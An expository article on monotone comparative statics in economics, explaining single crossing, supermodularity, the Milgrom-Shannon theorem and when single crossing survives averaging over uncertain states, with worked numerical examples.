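# Monotone comparative statics under uncertainty: when single crossing survives averaging and when it does not

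## Optimal choices that rise with a parameter, and what changes under uncertainty

In economic theory, comparative statics compares the best choice before and after a change in circumstances. Monotone comparative statics concerns only the direction in which the choice changes, and gives conditions under which a best choice rises, or at least does not fall, when a parameter rises. The standard conditions depend only on how the chooser ranks the available actions. A chooser who does not know the state of demand, or a rival's private information, maximises the average payoff over the possibilities. This makes the problem harder, because a condition on rankings can hold for every possibility and still fail for the average.

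The simplest case has no uncertainty. A monopolist can sell x units at a price of 10 − x each and has a constant cost per unit. Its profit depends on output and unit cost as follows.

| Output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at unit cost 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Profit at unit cost 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Profit at unit cost 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The best output is 2 when a unit costs 6 and 3 when a unit costs 4. The two outputs are equally good when a unit costs 5.

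The older way to derive this uses calculus. Let θ be the saving in unit cost, so that a unit costs 6 − θ, and write profit as f(x, θ). The derivative f_x is zero at the best output, and differentiating that equation gives −f_xθ / f_xx as the rate at which output responds to θ. Sarver (2023) notes in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* that this method assumes a smooth objective, strictly concave in x, with a solution in the interior of the feasible range. For a monopolist, concavity is partly a restriction on demand. Economists usually ensure it by assuming that the price falls faster and faster as output grows, which Sarver considers much less realistic than assuming only that the price falls.

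Yet f_xθ depends only on the cost function, so demand should not affect the direction of the response. In the table, the third unit adds 5 to revenue in every row and costs 6, 5 or 4, so the gain from producing 3 units instead of 2 rises from −1 to 0 to 1. A different demand curve would change the 5, but the gain would still rise from row to row.

### When a set of best choices has risen

Because choices can tie for best, the best choices form a set, which here changes with the parameter from {2} to {2, 3} to {3}. Economists usually compare such sets by the strong set order. A set B is higher than a set A in this order if, for any a in A and any b in B, the smaller of the two belongs to A and the larger belongs to B. The three sets above rise in this order, but {2, 4} is not higher than {1, 3}, because if we take 3 from {1, 3} and 2 from {2, 4}, the smaller number, 2, is not in {1, 3}.

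When sets rise in the strong set order, their largest and smallest elements rise too, if they exist. The converse fails, as {1, 3} and {2, 4} again show. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) uses a weaker order, which requires only that for each element of the lower set, the upper set contain one at least as high, and for each element of the upper set, the lower set contain one at least as low. Under this order, {2, 4} lies above {1, 3}. The paper takes the view that the strong set order's extra strength has no natural interpretation, and that the order is popular because it yields clean necessity results.

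### Conditions on the payoff

The monopolist's profit f(x, θ) has *increasing differences*, meaning that for any two outputs x′ > x, the gain from choosing the higher one, f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ), never falls as θ rises. Donald Topkis proved in 1978 that, when the choice is a single number, this is enough for the set of best choices to rise with θ in the strong set order. The result does not require derivatives, concavity or an interior solution, and it holds whether output comes in whole units or varies continuously.

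Increasing differences is also a stronger assumption than necessary. Suppose the gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one is −2, −1, 3, 1, 2 as the parameter rises. Increasing differences fails because the gain drops from 3 to 1, but the chooser's preference still switches only once, from the lower action to the higher. A function of the parameter is a *single-crossing function* if it stays nonnegative once it is nonnegative and stays positive once it is positive. A payoff has *single crossing differences* if, for any two actions, the gain from the higher one is a single-crossing function of the parameter. A gain of −2, 1, −1 would violate this condition.

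Pricing gives a less artificial instance. A firm with unit cost 1 faces demand p^(−α), where α is the elasticity of demand, and so earns p^(−α)(p − 1). For elasticities of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gain from charging 2 instead of 1.5 is about 0.028, −0.023, −0.036 and −0.035. The gain falls and then starts to recover, so profit does not have increasing differences in either direction. Its sign changes once all the same, from positive to negative, and the firm charges less when buyers are more sensitive to price. (To fit the definition, take −α as the parameter.)

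A choice with several components raises a further question, because the components act on one another. Sarver gives the example of an objective

f(x, y, θ) = 3θx + (2 + θ)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

A higher θ raises the gain from more x and from more y. The best choice is ½ of each at θ = 1, but 4/3 of x and 1/3 of y at θ = 2. Because x and y are substitutes, the large increase in x lowers the best choice of y.

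*Supermodularity* rules this out by requiring that raising one component never lower the gain from raising another. For two vectors x and y, let x ∧ y be the vector of coordinate-by-coordinate minima and x ∨ y the vector of maxima. Then f is supermodular if

f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

Suppose a workshop earns 0 with no additions, 2 with a new machine, 3 with a new worker and 7 with both. The machine adds 2 alone and 4 beside the worker, so the payoff is supermodular. If the earnings are instead 0, 3, 3 and 5, the payoff is not supermodular, because the machine adds 3 alone and only 2 beside the worker. But each addition still raises earnings with or without the other. This payoff is *quasi-supermodular*, meaning that if raising some components does not lower the payoff when the others are low, it does not lower it when the others are high, and a strict gain stays strict. When the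 choice is a single number, every payoff satisfies both conditions trivially.

### The theorem of 1994

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives two conditions on the payoff that are together necessary and sufficient for the set of best choices to rise in the strong set order whenever the parameter rises and the feasible set rises (in the same order). The payoff must be quasi-supermodular in the action and have single crossing differences in the action and the parameter. The result assumes that the actions form a lattice, meaning a set that contains the coordinate-by-coordinate minimum and maximum of any two of its members.

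For a single choice variable, the proof of sufficiency is short. Let x be a best choice at θ and x′ a best choice at a higher value θ′. Only the case where x is larger than x′ needs an argument. Since x is at least as good as x′ at θ, single crossing differences imply that it is also at least as good at θ′, so x is a best choice at θ′ too. If x′ were not a best choice at θ, x would be strictly better than x′ at θ and hence at θ′, which contradicts x′ being a best choice there. Both x and x′ are therefore best choices at both parameter values, so the strong set order holds.

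Single crossing differences is necessary if the best choice must rise with the parameter for every feasible set, because those sets include every pair of actions. If the best choice from each pair rises with the parameter, any preference for the higher action must persist as the parameter rises, which is what single crossing differences requires. Weaker conditions can suffice when there is one fixed feasible set or when only intervals are allowed. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) surveys several, including the interval dominance order that Quah and Strulovici introduced in 2009.

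Both of Milgrom and Shannon's conditions are *ordinal*. They depend only on the signs of payoff differences, so any strictly increasing transformation of the payoff preserves them. Supermodularity and increasing differences are *cardinal*. In general, only transformations of the form a + bf, with b positive, preserve them, as Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) note in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*. For example, squaring the workshop's payoffs of 0, 3, 3 and 5 gives 0, 9, 9 and 25. The ranking of the four options is unchanged, but the squared payoffs are supermodular (25 exceeds 9 + 9) and the original ones are not (5 is less than 3 + 3). *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) restates the theorem for preferences, without a payoff function. There, one preference counts as higher than another if it favors a higher alternative over a lower one whenever the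 other does.

Taking logarithms of the profit in the pricing example gives −α ln p + ln(p − 1), and the gain from a higher price now falls steadily as α rises. The transformation may also vary with the parameter. Sarver considers a monopolist that sells q units to each of N customers and earns NqP(q) − C(Nq). Dividing by N doesn't change the best q for a given N, and it leaves N only in the term −C(Nq)/N. If marginal cost falls with total output, quantity per customer therefore rises with the number of customers, whatever the demand curve.

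The theorem covers a parameter that moves through a whole range. Economists often want to compare just two regimes, and *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that a weaker condition is then enough. The exact condition is that if raising some components improves the payoff in the lower regime when the others are low, raising them must also improve the payoff in the higher regime when the others are high. A convenient way to verify this is to find a third regime in between whose payoff is quasi-supermodular. Any move to a higher action that improves the payoff in the lower regime must also do so in the middle one, and any that improves it in the middle regime must also do so in the higher one. The payoffs in the two regimes being compared need not be quasi-supermodular.

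The workshop with payoffs of 0, 3, 3 and 5 can serve as the middle problem. A tax of 2.5 on the machine changes the payoffs to 0 for neither, 0.5 for the machine, 3 for the worker and 2.5 for both. The machine is now profitable alone but lowers the payoff when added to the worker, so the payoffs are no longer quasi-supermodular. Even so, the best choice is the worker alone under the tax, and both without the tax or under a subsidy, which is the order the result predicts. The same method extends the opening example of the monopolist to many products. If revenue is supermodular, and the marginal cost of each product is always below some constant with one technology and always above it with the other, the cheaper technology leads to higher outputs. Neither cost function has to satisfy any complementarity condition. The method still requires single crossing, and it gives no conclusion about the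 path between the two regimes.

### Averaging over states

Now let the payoff depend on a state s that the chooser does not know: the strength of demand, say, or the return on an asset. If state s has probability p(s), the chooser maximises

V(x, θ) = Σ p(s) v(x, θ, s),

where the sum runs over the states (with a continuum of states, an integral replaces it). Milgrom and Shannon's theorem still applies, but to V. The economist usually has reasons to assume something about v, the payoff in a known state, and has to find out whether V inherits it.

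The cardinal conditions pass through the sum at once. For increasing differences,

V(x′, θ) − V(x, θ) = Σ p(s) [v(x′, θ, s) − v(x, θ, s)],

and a sum of nondecreasing functions of θ with nonnegative weights is nondecreasing. For supermodularity, leaving θ out of the notation,

V(x ∧ y) + V(x ∨ y) − V(x) − V(y) = Σ p(s) [v(x ∧ y, s) + v(x ∨ y, s) − v(x, s) − v(y, s)] ≥ 0,

since no bracket is negative.

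No such line exists for the ordinal conditions, because the sign of a sum depends on the sizes of its terms. Suppose that a higher action gains 3 in a boom and loses 2 in a slump, and that the two states are equally likely. The average gain is ½. Doubling all payoffs in the slump doesn't change the ranking of the actions within either state, so it doesn't affect the choice of someone who knows the state. But it changes the average gain to −½, which reverses the choice of someone who doesn't. The rankings within each state therefore don't determine the ranking of averages, and averaging does not always preserve single crossing differences or quasi-supermodularity.

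Addition in general can destroy single crossing, and Sarver proves a sharp version of this for a case without uncertainty. Suppose a second unit of some input raises revenue by 5 at a low parameter value and by 3 at a high one. Revenue has single crossing differences because both gains are positive. If the input costs 4 a unit, the net gain falls from 1 to −1, so the firm buys less when the parameter rises. Whenever a gain falls as the parameter rises, any price between its two values produces the same reversal. The payoff net of a linear cost therefore has single crossing differences at every price if and only if the original payoff has increasing differences.

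Quah and Strulovici (2012) explain in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* why assuming increasing differences is often too restrictive. A firm that cares about risk maximises the expected utility of profit, and utility need not preserve increasing differences. Suppose two outputs earn profits of 4 and 9 before a fall in costs, and 36 and 42.25 after it. The gain in profit from the higher output rises from 5 to 6.25, but if utility is the square root of profit, the gain in utility falls from 1 to ½. The gain keeps its sign, so the firm's utility in each state still has single crossing differences, but unlike increasing differences, this property may not survive averaging across states.

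Monotone conclusions sometimes survive uncertainty. Dekel and colleagues study a chooser who starts from an optimum, sees the parameter rise, and can adjust only at a cost. They assume Milgrom and Shannon's two conditions on the underlying payoff, plus the mild condition that cancelling all the upward parts of an adjustment, or all the downward parts, never raises its cost. Then some best new choice is at least as high as the old one. This holds even if the cost is unknown when the choice is made and the chooser is risk-averse, because cancelling the downward adjustments in any new choice gives a choice at least as good in every state. That choice is therefore at least as good on average, whatever the sizes of the gains. In the other problems of this kind, the higher action is typically better in some states and worse in others.

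### Where the parameter enters

In the formula for V above, the parameter acts on payoffs and leaves the probabilities alone. A cost saving is of this kind. A parameter can instead act on the probabilities, as when an investor reads an encouraging report about an asset whose possible returns stay the same. The objective is then

V(x, θ) = Σ p(s | θ) v(x, s),

and any conclusion depends on what it means for beliefs to become more favourable.

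The weaker of the two usual meanings is *first-order stochastic dominance*, under which the probability that the state exceeds any given level never falls. Equivalently, the expected value of every nondecreasing function of the state is at least as great as before. For example, if the state is low, middling or high with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, changing them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 is such a shift. If v has increasing differences in the action and the state, the gain from a higher action is a nondecreasing function of the state, so its expected value rises with the shift. V then has increasing differences in the action and θ, and for a single choice variable the best action rises.

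A *monotone likelihood ratio shift* is more demanding. It raises the weight of every higher state relative to every lower one, so the ratio of new to old probability must never fall as the state rises. The change just described fails this condition because its ratios are 0.5, 1.67 and 1. A change to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 satisfies it, with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.67. Sarver shows that, for distributions with continuous, positive densities, the condition is equivalent to first-order stochastic dominance within every interval of states, not just overall. The discrete example illustrates the same point. Before the change to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, someone who learned that the state was not low would have put the chance of a high state at one half. Afterwards they would put it at 0.375, so the change makes beliefs better overall but worse given that news.

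The property behind such shifts is *log-supermodularity*. A nonnegative function h(s, θ) is log-supermodular if, for s′ > s and θ′ > θ,

h(s, θ) h(s′, θ′) ≥ h(s, θ′) h(s′, θ).

Where h is positive, this is equivalent to log h being supermodular. Suppose the probabilities of the three states change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5. For the low and high states, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A family of probabilities indexed by θ is log-supermodular exactly when every increase in θ is a monotone likelihood ratio shift. Normal distributions with mean θ and a common variance are an example.

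How strong a shift in the distribution an economist must assume depends on the payoff function. In *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998), Susan Athey studies this trade-off by looking for the weakest pairs of assumptions, one on the payoff function and one on the distribution, that guarantee a monotone best choice.

In a *Bayesian game* the parameter can enter in both places. Each player observes a private signal, holds beliefs about the signals of the others, and then acts. A strategy assigns an action to each signal the player might receive, and a monotone strategy assigns weakly higher actions to higher signals. The other players' signals play the part of the unknown state. With two players, if player 2 follows the strategy a₂, the *interim payoff* of player 1 after signal θ₁ is

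V₁(x, θ₁) = Σ p(θ₂ | θ₁) v₁(x, a₂(θ₂), θ₁, θ₂),

where the sum runs over player 2's possible signals. Player 1's own signal appears in the payoff, because it may be informative about costs or demand, and again in the probabilities, because it may be informative about what player 2 has seen.

The signals are usually assumed to be *affiliated*, meaning that their joint density is log-supermodular. Suppose two shops on the same street each receive a high or a low signal about evening trade. Both signals are high with probability 0.4, both are low with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1. Since 0.4 × 0.4 exceeds 0.1 × 0.1, the signals are affiliated. The probability that one shop's signal is high is 0.2 if the other's is low and 0.8 if the other's is high.

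Suppose staying open late costs a shop 2 and brings in 1 after a low signal or 2 after a high one, plus another 2 if the other shop is also open. If the other shop opens late only after a high signal, the interim gain from opening late is 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 2 = −0.6 after a low signal and 2 + 0.8 × 2 − 2 = 1.6 after a high one. Of this 2.2 increase, 1 comes from the direct effect on the shop's own trade and 1.2 from the change in its beliefs about whether the other shop will be open.

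Here the two effects reinforce each other, and the shop's best reply to a monotone strategy is monotone. Proofs that an equilibrium in monotone strategies exists often rely on this property of best replies, and for these proofs it is enough that interim payoffs have single crossing differences. Quah and Strulovici warn that interim payoffs may not have them, even when the signals are affiliated and each player's payoff has single crossing differences at every combination of signals.

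## Two possible states: when an average of single-crossing payoffs stops being single-crossing

The smallest example of the failure has two actions, two states and two values of the parameter. States A and B are equally likely, and the table gives the gain from choosing the higher action instead of the lower one.

| Gain from the higher action | Low parameter | High parameter |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 | 1 |
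| State B | −2 | −1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Someone who knows the state is A chooses the higher action at both parameter values, and someone who knows it is B chooses the lower action at both. The gain in each state is therefore a single-crossing function of the parameter. But someone who doesn't know the state chooses the higher action when the parameter is low and the lower action when it is high.

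The rise in the parameter shrinks the gain in A by two-thirds but the loss in B by only a quarter. If p is the probability of A, the higher action is worth choosing at the low parameter when 3p is at least 2(1 − p), that is, when the odds of A against B are at least 2/3. At the high parameter, the odds must be at least 1.5. The break-even probability of A therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and anyone whose p lies between these two numbers switches to the lower action.

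Suppose instead that the gain in A falls from 3 to 2.5, with state B as before. As the parameter rises, the break-even odds fall from 2/3 to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and the break-even probability falls from 0.4 to 0.375, so no p makes the choice fall. With equally likely states, the average gain is 0.5 at both parameter values. The payoff still does not have increasing differences, because the gain in A declines. Since the loss in B shrinks by a quarter, the gain in A can also shrink by up to a quarter, to 2.25, before the choice falls for some p.

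### Signed-ratio monotonicity

Quah and Strulovici turn this comparison of proportions into a general condition. Let f(θ) and g(θ) be the gains from the higher action in two states, both single-crossing functions of the parameter. They obey *signed-ratio monotonicity* if, at every θ where g(θ) < 0 < f(θ),

−g(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −g(θ′)/f(θ′) for every θ′ > θ,

and if the same holds with f and g exchanged. The ratio is the break-even odds from the example, so the condition requires that the break-even odds never rise. In the first version of the example they rise from 2/3 to 1.5, and in the second they fall from 2/3 to 0.6.

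The denominator f(θ′) is positive because f is single-crossing and was already positive at θ. If g has become nonnegative by θ′, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the inequality holds. Two gains that never have opposite signs satisfy the condition trivially. Two nondecreasing gains also satisfy it, because the negative one shrinks in size while the positive one grows. Quah and Strulovici give an extreme example of failure, in which one gain is sin θ + 2, which is always positive, and the other is −2. Their sum is sin θ, which changes sign repeatedly.

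Signed-ratio monotonicity is a cardinal condition, but it is weaker than requiring both gains to be nondecreasing. Multiplying all the payoffs in one state by a positive constant doesn't affect it, because this rescales the ratio equally at every θ. Multiplying the gains in both states by a common positive factor doesn't affect it either, even if the factor varies with θ, because the factor cancels in the ratio.

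The common factor gives another way to understand the condition. Dividing every gain at a given θ by the same positive number leaves the sign of the average unchanged, so the average is single-crossing if some such division makes all the gains nondecreasing in θ. In the repaired example, dividing the gains of 2.5 and −1.5 at the high parameter by 0.8 gives 3.125 and −1.875, which are higher than the gains of 3 and −2 at the low parameter. No divisor works in the original example, because raising the gain in A from 1 to at least 3 requires a divisor of at most 1/3, and keeping the loss in B no larger than 2 requires one of at least 0.75. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) proves that if the functions are smooth and satisfy a strict version of the condition, some common factor makes every function strictly monotone.

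### The result for two states

Let f and g be single-crossing functions. Quah and Strulovici show (Proposition 1) that αf + βg is a single-crossing function for all nonnegative α and β if and only if f and g obey signed-ratio monotonicity.

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose that g(θ) < 0 < f(θ) and let the weight α be −g(θ)/f(θ). The sum αf + g is then zero at θ. If the sum is single-crossing, it must be nonnegative at any higher θ′, so αf(θ′) ≥ −g(θ′). Dividing by the positive number f(θ′) gives α ≥ −g(θ′)/f(θ′), which is the required inequality. In the original example α is 2/3, and the sum falls from 2 − 2 = 0 to 2/3 − 1.5, or about −0.83, so it is not single-crossing.

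To prove that the condition is sufficient, we can assume both weights are positive, since the result is immediate if either is zero. Dividing the sum by β doesn't change its sign, so we can set β = 1. Suppose αf(θ) + g(θ) ≥ 0.

If f(θ) and g(θ) are both nonnegative, they stay nonnegative at θ′, and so does the sum. If the sum is also positive at θ, at least one of the two functions is positive there and stays positive at θ′, so the sum does too.

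Otherwise one of them is negative at θ, say g. Then f(θ) must be positive, and

α ≥ −g(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −g(θ′)/f(θ′).

The first inequality rearranges the assumption that the sum is nonnegative at θ, and the second is signed-ratio monotonicity. Multiplying by f(θ′) gives αf(θ′) + g(θ′) ≥ 0. If the sum is positive at θ, the first inequality is strict, so the sum is also positive at θ′. If f is the negative function instead, the same argument applies with f and g exchanged.

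### Any number of states

Theorem 1 in the same paper extends the result to any number of states, including a continuum. If the gain in each state is a single-crossing function of the parameter, and every pair of states obeys signed-ratio monotonicity, then the average gain is a single-crossing function whatever the weights. With a continuum of states, the theorem also assumes that the gain is a bounded and measurable function of the state. Conversely, if the average is a single-crossing function for every choice of weights, then every pair of states obeys signed-ratio monotonicity.

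The proof for a finite number of states splits the sum into pieces that each involve at most two states. Quah and Strulovici illustrate it with three functions whose values at θ are 1, −2 and 3, for a total of 2. We can write the sum as

[f₁ + ½f₂] + [½f₂ + ⅓f₃] + [⅔f₃].

At θ the brackets equal 0, 0 and 2. Each bracket is a nonnegative combination of at most two functions, so by Proposition 1 each is single-crossing and stays nonnegative at higher parameter values, and so does the total. For example, suppose the three values change to 0.8, −1.2 and 2. The ratio of the loss to the first gain falls from 2 to 1.5, and its ratio to the second gain falls from 0.67 to 0.6, so the condition holds. The brackets become 0.2, about 0.07 and about 1.33, for a total of 1.6.

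The same procedure works for any finite number of functions. Each step takes the remaining function with the smallest nonzero absolute value at θ and combines it with just enough of a function of the opposite sign to make the two cancel at θ. This uses up at least one function each time, so the procedure ends, and because the total was nonnegative, anything left is nonnegative too. The procedure also works with unequal probabilities, because multiplying each function by its probability preserves signed-ratio monotonicity.

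For a continuum of states, Quah and Strulovici approximate the integral by finite sums and take limits. A limit of positive numbers can be zero, so this shows only that an average positive at θ is nonnegative at θ′. They then show that it is positive at θ′ by adding a little weight on one state. Suppose the average is positive at θ and some state has a negative gain at θ′. Adding a small enough weight on that state keeps the average positive at θ, so the new average is nonnegative at θ′. But the added weight contributes a negative amount at θ′, so the original average must be positive there.

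Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, connect the condition with comparisons of risk aversion. They also correct a slip in the original theorem, which omits the requirement that the gain in each state be a single-crossing function. Without this requirement, the theorem would be false even for one state. A gain that goes from 1 to −1 satisfies signed-ratio monotonicity trivially, because it never has the opposite sign to itself, but it is not single-crossing. In the corrected version, for a finite number of states, the average is a single-crossing function for every probability distribution if and only if the gain in each state is single-crossing and the gains satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

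An average that meets these conditions need not rise with the parameter. In a 2010 version of their paper, Quah and Strulovici combine 1/θ, −1/θ² and 1, for positive θ, into

1/θ − 2/θ² + 1.

This function crosses zero at θ = 1, reaches a maximum of 1.125 at θ = 4, and then declines towards 1. It falls over most of its domain but changes sign only once.

### Why every pair has to be checked

It would save work if we could line up the states and compare only neighbours. Signed-ratio monotonicity doesn't allow this, because it is not transitive: f and g can satisfy it, and f and h can satisfy it, while g and h do not. Quah and Strulovici show this with the functions

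f(θ) = θ² + 1, g(θ) = θ³ and h(θ) = e^(−θ).

The functions f and h are positive everywhere, so they satisfy the condition trivially. For f and g, only negative values of θ matter, since g is nonnegative elsewhere, and over those values the ratio −g/f falls steadily, from 1.6 at θ = −2 to 0.5 at θ = −1 and to 0 at θ = 0. For g and h, however, the ratio −g/h rises from about 1.17 at θ = −4 to about 1.34 at θ = −3, then falls to about 1.08 at θ = −2.

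Proposition 1 then implies that some weighted sum of g and h is not single-crossing. One such sum is 1.25e^(−θ) + θ³, which is about 4.2 at θ = −4, −1.9 at θ = −3 and 1.2 at θ = −2. As θ rises through these values, a chooser with this average gain would switch from the higher action to the lower one and back.

With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. *Contesting fake news* (2025) applies the finite version of the theorem to a sum of four functions, so there are six pairs. In economic problems, economists usually look for assumptions that guarantee the condition for all pairs at once. Quah and Strulovici do this for a firm that does not know the demand for its product, using assumptions about demand and the firm's attitude to risk. When the unknown state is a list of other players' signals, they regard the condition for all pairs as very strong, and they prove a version that compares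 fewer pairs.

### What it means for the condition to be necessary

Signed-ratio monotonicity is necessary only if the average must be single-crossing for every set of weights, rather than for one particular distribution. In the original example the condition fails, but if A has probability 0.7, the average gain falls from 1.5 to 0.25, so the choice stays the same. An economist who knows this probability needs to check only whether that one average is single-crossing.

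The proof of necessity in Theorem 1 depends on the freedom to choose the weights. If two states violate the condition, Quah and Strulovici put all the weight on those two and choose the proportions as in Proposition 1. Requiring every state to have a positive probability would not ensure that the average is single-crossing. In the example, beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 produce a strict reversal, which would survive adding a third state with a probability of one in a million. Requiring a minimum probability might ensure single crossing. If the economist is sure that A has a probability of at least 0.6, the average is single-crossing despite the violation.

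How much the necessity result matters therefore depends on the problem. If the economist wants a prediction about people whose beliefs are unknown, or about many people with different beliefs, "for every set of weights" is a reasonable standard. If the distribution comes from data, or belongs to a narrow family such as the normal distributions, the standard may be much too strict.

The theorem also concerns one pair of actions at a time. With more than two actions, the best choice rises for every feasible set and every belief only if the gain from each higher action over each lower one satisfies the condition separately. The weights stay fixed while the parameter changes, although the theorem also covers cases in which the parameter changes the probabilities.

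### Counting changes of sign

Mathematicians studied a closely related question long before economists did. A *minor* of a matrix is the determinant of a square block obtained by keeping some of the rows and the same number of columns. A matrix is *totally positive* if all its minors are nonnegative. Schoenberg, in *On Pólya frequency functions. II*, recalls a result from 1930 that multiplying a list of numbers by a totally positive matrix cannot increase the number of sign changes in the list. This is the *variation diminishing property*. When the number of sign changes stays the same, the signs also come in the same order.

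Total positivity of order k requires every minor with at most k rows to be nonnegative. (Choudhury (2024), in *The history of variation diminution*, reserves the name for strictly positive minors.) For order two, this means that the entries and all two-by-two minors are nonnegative, which is equivalent to log-supermodularity. This is enough to ensure that multiplying the matrix by a list that changes sign once gives a list that changes sign at most once.

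The two-state example fits this description. We can write the sizes of the gains as a matrix with a row for each parameter value and a column for each state, with the losing state first.

| Size of the gain or loss | State B | State A |
|---|---|---|
| Low parameter | 2 | 3 |
| High parameter | 1.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (−½, ½) gives the two average gains, 0.5 and −0.25. The list changes sign from negative to positive, and the averages change sign from positive to negative. The order has reversed, and the determinant, 2 × 1 − 3 × 1.5 = −2.5, is indeed negative. With 2.5 in place of 1, the determinant is 2 × 2.5 − 3 × 1.5 = 0.5. More generally, multiplying out the fractions in the definition of signed-ratio monotonicity gives

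[−g(θ)] f(θ′) − [−g(θ′)] f(θ) ≥ 0,

which is the requirement that this determinant be nonnegative.

Choi and Smith (2017), in *Ordinal aggregation results via Karlin's variation diminishing property*, show that Quah and Strulovici's condition is equivalent to total positivity of order two, a property studied by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The aggregation theorem is therefore a case of the variation diminishing property.

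Determinants also give a short proof of the theorem for a finite number of states. Let N be the total loss over the states with a negative gain at θ, and P the total gain over the states with a positive gain at θ, both weighted by probability. Let N′ and P′ be the totals at θ′ for the same two groups, counting a loss that has become a gain as a negative loss. Then NP′ − N′P is a weighted sum of the determinants for all pairs with one state from each group, so it is nonnegative. If P ≥ N > 0, it follows that P′ ≥ N′. States with zero gain at θ cannot lower the average at θ′, so the average stays nonnegative.

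The same reasoning applies when the parameter changes the probabilities. Suppose that the higher action loses in low states and gains in high ones, by an amount d(s) that does not depend on θ, and that state s has probability p(s | θ). The average gain is the sum of d(s)p(s | θ), and each term keeps its sign as θ rises. For a losing state s and a gaining state s′, the ratio in the definition is

−d(s)p(s | θ) / [d(s′)p(s′ | θ)].

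It never rises if higher values of θ bring monotone likelihood ratio shifts, because s′ is the higher state and gains weight relative to s. The average gain is then a single-crossing function of θ, which is how Quah and Strulovici obtain the classical result.

Orrillo (2026), in *Strictly Speaking*, traces this result to Karlin and asks when a stronger conclusion holds, namely that an average gain of zero or more at one value of θ is positive at every higher value. For a continuum of states with positive and continuous densities, this holds for every such d that is not zero almost everywhere if and only if every likelihood ratio rises strictly with the state. If a likelihood ratio is constant over some range of states, losses and gains within that range can be chosen to average zero at both values of θ that the ratio compares.

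### Sums of single-peaked payoffs

A related problem arises even without a parameter. A payoff is *single-peaked*, or quasi-concave, if it never rises again once it has fallen as the action increases. Apart from flat stretches, someone with such a payoff who finds that small changes in either direction make things worse has found the best action. But an average of single-peaked payoffs can have two peaks.

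Suppose an organiser must book a small, medium or large hall before knowing whether few or many guests will come, and considers both equally likely.

| Payoff | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few guests | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Many guests | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both payoffs are single-peaked, with the peak at one end, but their average is lowest in the middle. In the table, moving from a small to a medium hall gains 1 with many guests and loses 3 with few, while moving from medium to large gains 3 and loses 1, so the ratio of gain to loss rises from 1/3 to 3. If a medium hall earned 3 in each case, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1/3, and the average would be 2, 3 and 2, with one peak.

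Choi and Smith give a general condition for smooth functions: a weighted sum of single-peaked functions is single-peaked if the increasing portion of each is more risk-averse than any decreasing portion. The risk aversion of a function u is measured by −u″/u′, the proportional rate at which its slope shrinks. An upward slope must therefore shrink at least as fast, proportionally, as any downward slope at the same point. The ratio of the upward slope to the size of the downward one then never rises, as with the better medium hall.

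They obtain this from total positivity of order three, as part of a general result about functions that cross zero several times. Order three covers lists with up to two sign changes. This suits single-peaked functions, because subtracting any constant from one gives a function with at most two sign changes, from negative to positive and back.

One can also reach single-peakedness through the slope, since a smooth function is single-peaked if minus its slope is a single-crossing function of the action. Quah and Strulovici use this to recover a known result about a monopolist with inverse demand P(x), the price at which it can sell x units, and cost C(x). Minus the slope of profit is the sum of two functions,

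−P(x) and −xP′(x) + C′(x).

The first function is negative, and the second is positive if price falls and cost rises with output. Signed-ratio monotonicity requires that the second function divided by P(x), which equals x[−P′(x)/P(x)] + C′(x)/P(x), never fall as output rises. If the logarithm of P is concave, −P′(x)/P(x) never falls with output, so the first term never falls. If marginal cost never falls, the second term never falls either, because price is declining. Profit is therefore single-peaked under these two conditions.

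Profit need not be concave. With P(x) = 10e^(−x) and a unit cost of 1, the second derivative of profit is 10e^(−x)(x − 2), which is positive at outputs above 2, yet profit has only one peak.

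## A firm that does not know its price or demand when its costs fall

Firms often have to fix their output before they know the price. The parameter here is again a saving in cost. A fall in marginal cost never lowers a firm's output if the firm knows its demand, but under uncertainty it can, even when the firm is too small to affect the price.

Suppose a firm can make 0, 1 or 2 units. The price is 15 with probability 16/17 and 1 with probability 1/17. The firm's utility from a profit of z is z − z²/20, which rises with z over all the profits that can occur.

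| | Utility of one unit | Utility of two units | Gain from the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 11, price 15 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Unit cost 11, price 1 | −15 | −40 | −25 |
| Unit cost 10.1, price 15 | 3.70 | 5.00 | 1.30 |
| Unit cost 10.1, price 1 | −13.24 | −34.76 | −21.52 |

Making nothing always gives an expected utility of 0. At a unit cost of 11, the expected utility of two units is 36.8/17 and that of one unit is 36.2/17, so the firm makes two. At a unit cost of 10.1, the figures are about 45.21/17 for two units and 45.95/17 for one, so it makes one. The firm makes less at the lower cost, which would not happen if it knew the price. At a price of 15 it would make two units at either cost, and at a price of 1 it would make none.

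The second unit adds the difference between price and unit cost to profit. When the cost falls, this difference rises from 4 to 4.9 at the high price and from −10 to −9.1 at the low price, so profit has increasing differences. Utility has only single crossing differences, as in the earlier example with square-root utility, because a lower cost raises the profit from both outputs and moves the firm to a flatter part of the utility curve, where each extra unit of profit adds less utility. At the high price, the second unit raised profit from 4 to 8 before the cost fell and raises it from 4.9 to 9.8 afterwards.

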